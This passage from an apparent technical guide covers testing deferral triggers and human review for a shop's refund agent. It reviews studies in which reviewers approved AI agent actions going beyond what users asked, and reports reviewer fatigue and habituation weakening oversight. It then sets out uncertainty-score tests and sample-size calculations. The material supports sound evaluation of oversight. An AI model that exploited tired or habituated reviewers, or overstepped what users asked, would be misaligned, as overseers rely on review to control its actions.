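Reviewers miss many errors even in short experiments. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who reviewed an agent's actions one by one approved 96 of the 238 actions that went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) approved 55% of unsafe requests when they saw a conventional prompt, but 33% when they also saw a chronological log of the agent's actions. Because the information on the screen makes a large difference, the shop should test with the screen its staff will use.

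People seem to become less careful in longer sessions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts, which doesn't by itself show carelessness because most of those prompts are probably harmless. The software site Hyrax describes a test in which people blocked only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while an automated classifier blocked 89% throughout. Anthropic was making the case for automated review, so independent replication would be valuable.

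*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who reviewed code from AI agents on public software projects. Over 11,429 reviews, the approval rate rose from 28% in each reviewer's first tenth of reviews to 42% in the last tenth. Comments per review fell by 22%. The median wait for a review grew from 3.9 hours in the first half of each person's reviews to 13.5 hours in the second. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient. However, the study did not measure code quality directly, and the agents may have improved.

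The mix of referred cases matters as well as their number. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, asked 226 people to sort 150 galaxy images into smooth and non-smooth. People classified 72% of the smooth galaxies correctly when half the images were smooth, but only 62% when 90% were. They may have expected a more even mix and started to doubt correct answers after a long run of the same one. Deferral rules can easily produce a lopsided mix. On a set of chest X-rays, three rules that each deferred about 10% of all cases deferred 38% to 48% of those in the rarer class. If the shop's trigger sends a colleague almost only subscriptions that should be refused, the error rate $h$ from the colleague's ordinary work may no longer apply.

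In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated how a reviewer's tiredness affects oversight of 125 proposed agent actions. The simulated reviewer made no mistakes for the first 50 cases, then lost 2 percentage points of reliability with each further case, to a minimum of 20%. Escalating every action let 39% of the dangerous ones through, while escalating 72% of actions let 22% through. This result follows from the assumed rate of tiring, so it is a reason to measure reviewers at several workloads rather than evidence of which workload is best.

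Delay also grows faster than the number of referrals. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), each deferred case joins a queue for an expert, so the cost of deferring depends on how long the queue already is. For one reviewer with random arrivals and exponentially distributed review times, the average time from referral to decision is

$$\frac{1}{\mu - \lambda}$$

where $\mu$ is the number of cases the reviewer can handle per hour and $\lambda$ is the number that arrive. If the reviewer can handle 20 an hour, the average is 12 minutes with 15 arrivals an hour and an hour with 19. The test should charge each trigger for this waiting time, since a refund that arrives a day late may lose the customer anyway.

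The shop can measure reviewers' attention directly by mixing drafts with known errors into the queue at light, normal and heavy workloads and counting how many the reviewers catch. A record of approvals alone can't replace this test because, as *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out, it doesn't show whether an approval was careful or automatic. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that nearly all of its evidence on human oversight predates agents that work on long tasks, which is another reason for the shop to collect its own.

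### Changing the task, the tool and the wording

A useful epistemic score should respond to some changes and ignore others, so the shop should write down the expected response before each test.

| Change | What a useful score should do | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold gift subscriptions from all training and threshold data | Rise on subscriptions and stay level on toasters | Subscriptions score no higher than routine returns |
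| Have the order tool return data in a new layout | Rise on steps where the agent now makes more errors | Errors rise and the score doesn't |
| Have the tool return old data in the usual layout | Stay level, since the input looks normal | The shop has no other check for stale data |
| Rephrase requests without changing their meaning | Stay level if accuracy does | Unusual phrasing alone triggers deferral |
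| Remove the item's name so that the request is ambiguous | Stay level while token entropy rises | Cases go to a colleague instead of back to the customer |

The withheld type of case should depend on a rule that the model could learn only from the shop's own data. If the base model already learned the answer in pretraining, a low uncertainty score would be correct, and the test would not show whether the score detects missing knowledge.

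A test that changes the wording of problems also needs to check whether the model's accuracy falls. Samplawski and colleagues trained models on logic puzzles drawn as circuits and tested them on the same kind of puzzle written as formulas, then did the reverse. The models performed well when going from circuits to formulas but not from formulas to circuits, so a good uncertainty score would rise only in the second case.

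### The added-data test

A high score on withheld subscriptions could mean the agent lacks data or that subscriptions are difficult. To tell these apart, the shop adds decided subscriptions to the training data and checks whether the score falls.

Each training set should contain all the smaller ones, with sizes such as 0, 4, 20, 100 and 500 subscriptions. The shop retrains the adapter on each set, recomputes the curvature and scores the same unseen subscriptions every time. The prior precision must stay fixed because it also affects the score.

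The test also needs two controls. In one, the shop adds toaster returns instead, which should barely change the score on subscriptions. In the other, it adds subscriptions with randomly assigned decisions. No amount of data can make those decisions predictable, so token entropy should stay high while the epistemic score falls. The table shows the logit variance of a subscription in the two-weight model with a prior precision of 1. The subscription weight is fixed at 2.2 for the consistent policy and at zero for the random decisions.

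| Subscriptions in the training data | Consistent policy | Random decisions | Only toasters added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 1.00 |

A Laplace score passes part of this test almost automatically, because every added case increases the curvature whether its label is right or wrong. The test must therefore also require the agent's error rate on subscriptions to fall. If the score falls and the errors remain, the agent has become confident without learning the policy. The score part of the test can still catch problems. The adapter that Rosso and colleagues fitted to Phi-2 would have failed it, since its uncertainty stayed flat as the fine-tuning data grew.

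Researchers have long used versions of this test. *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (2017) found that epistemic uncertainty fell as the training set grew, while aleatoric uncertainty stayed about the same. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) varied the amount of data and the label noise in separate experiments. In one of its examples, dropout underestimated epistemic uncertainty where the noise was high, so a deferral rule could miss unfamiliar cases that are also ambiguous.

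For the noise experiment, *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) divides the percentage rise in epistemic uncertainty by the percentage rise in aleatoric uncertainty. A ratio above 0.3 counts as substantial contamination. If random labels raised aleatoric uncertainty by 50% and epistemic uncertainty by 20%, the ratio would be 0.4. But some rise in epistemic uncertainty can be legitimate, because a model often learns less from a noisy label than from a clean one.

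### How many cases the test needs

Suppose the agent acts alone on $n$ independent cases and none ends in disaster. The 95% upper limit on the disaster rate $p$ is the value at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If 300 test cases produce no disasters, the upper limit on the disaster rate is about 1%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases without a disaster. A single disaster in those 3,000 raises the limit to about 0.16%, and the shop would then need about 4,700 cases in total, with no second disaster, to get back to 0.1%. The shop should choose the sample size in advance, because extending a test until the result looks good invalidates the calculation.

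When a test measures how safe the agent is on its own, only the cases it did not defer count towards $n$, and those cases must be independent. Steps from the same task usually are not independent, so it is safer to count whole tasks. If each task has 20 steps and the correlation between their outcomes is 0.1, a standard correction divides the sample size by $1 + 19 \times 0.1 = 2.9$, so 3,000 steps are equivalent to roughly 1,000 independent ones.

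Comparing two triggers can take even more cases. In the earlier example, token entropy left 41 errors per 1,000 steps and the curvature score left 35. Suppose the two triggers led to different final results on 46 of every 1,000 cases. A test that runs both triggers on the same cases would need about 10,000 cases for an 80% chance of detecting the difference in errors at the usual 5% significance level. If each trigger defers a tenth of the cases, the test requires 2,000 reviews, which cost $10,000 at $5 each. If the shop can't afford this, a smaller test can still detect large differences, but the shop should not treat a small one as proof that curvature helps.

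Even if a test of 3,000 cases produces no disasters, an agent that takes 10,000 steps a day could still cause nearly ten a day. The shop should keep a fixed rule that requires human approval for account deletions and unusually large payments, whatever the uncertainty score.
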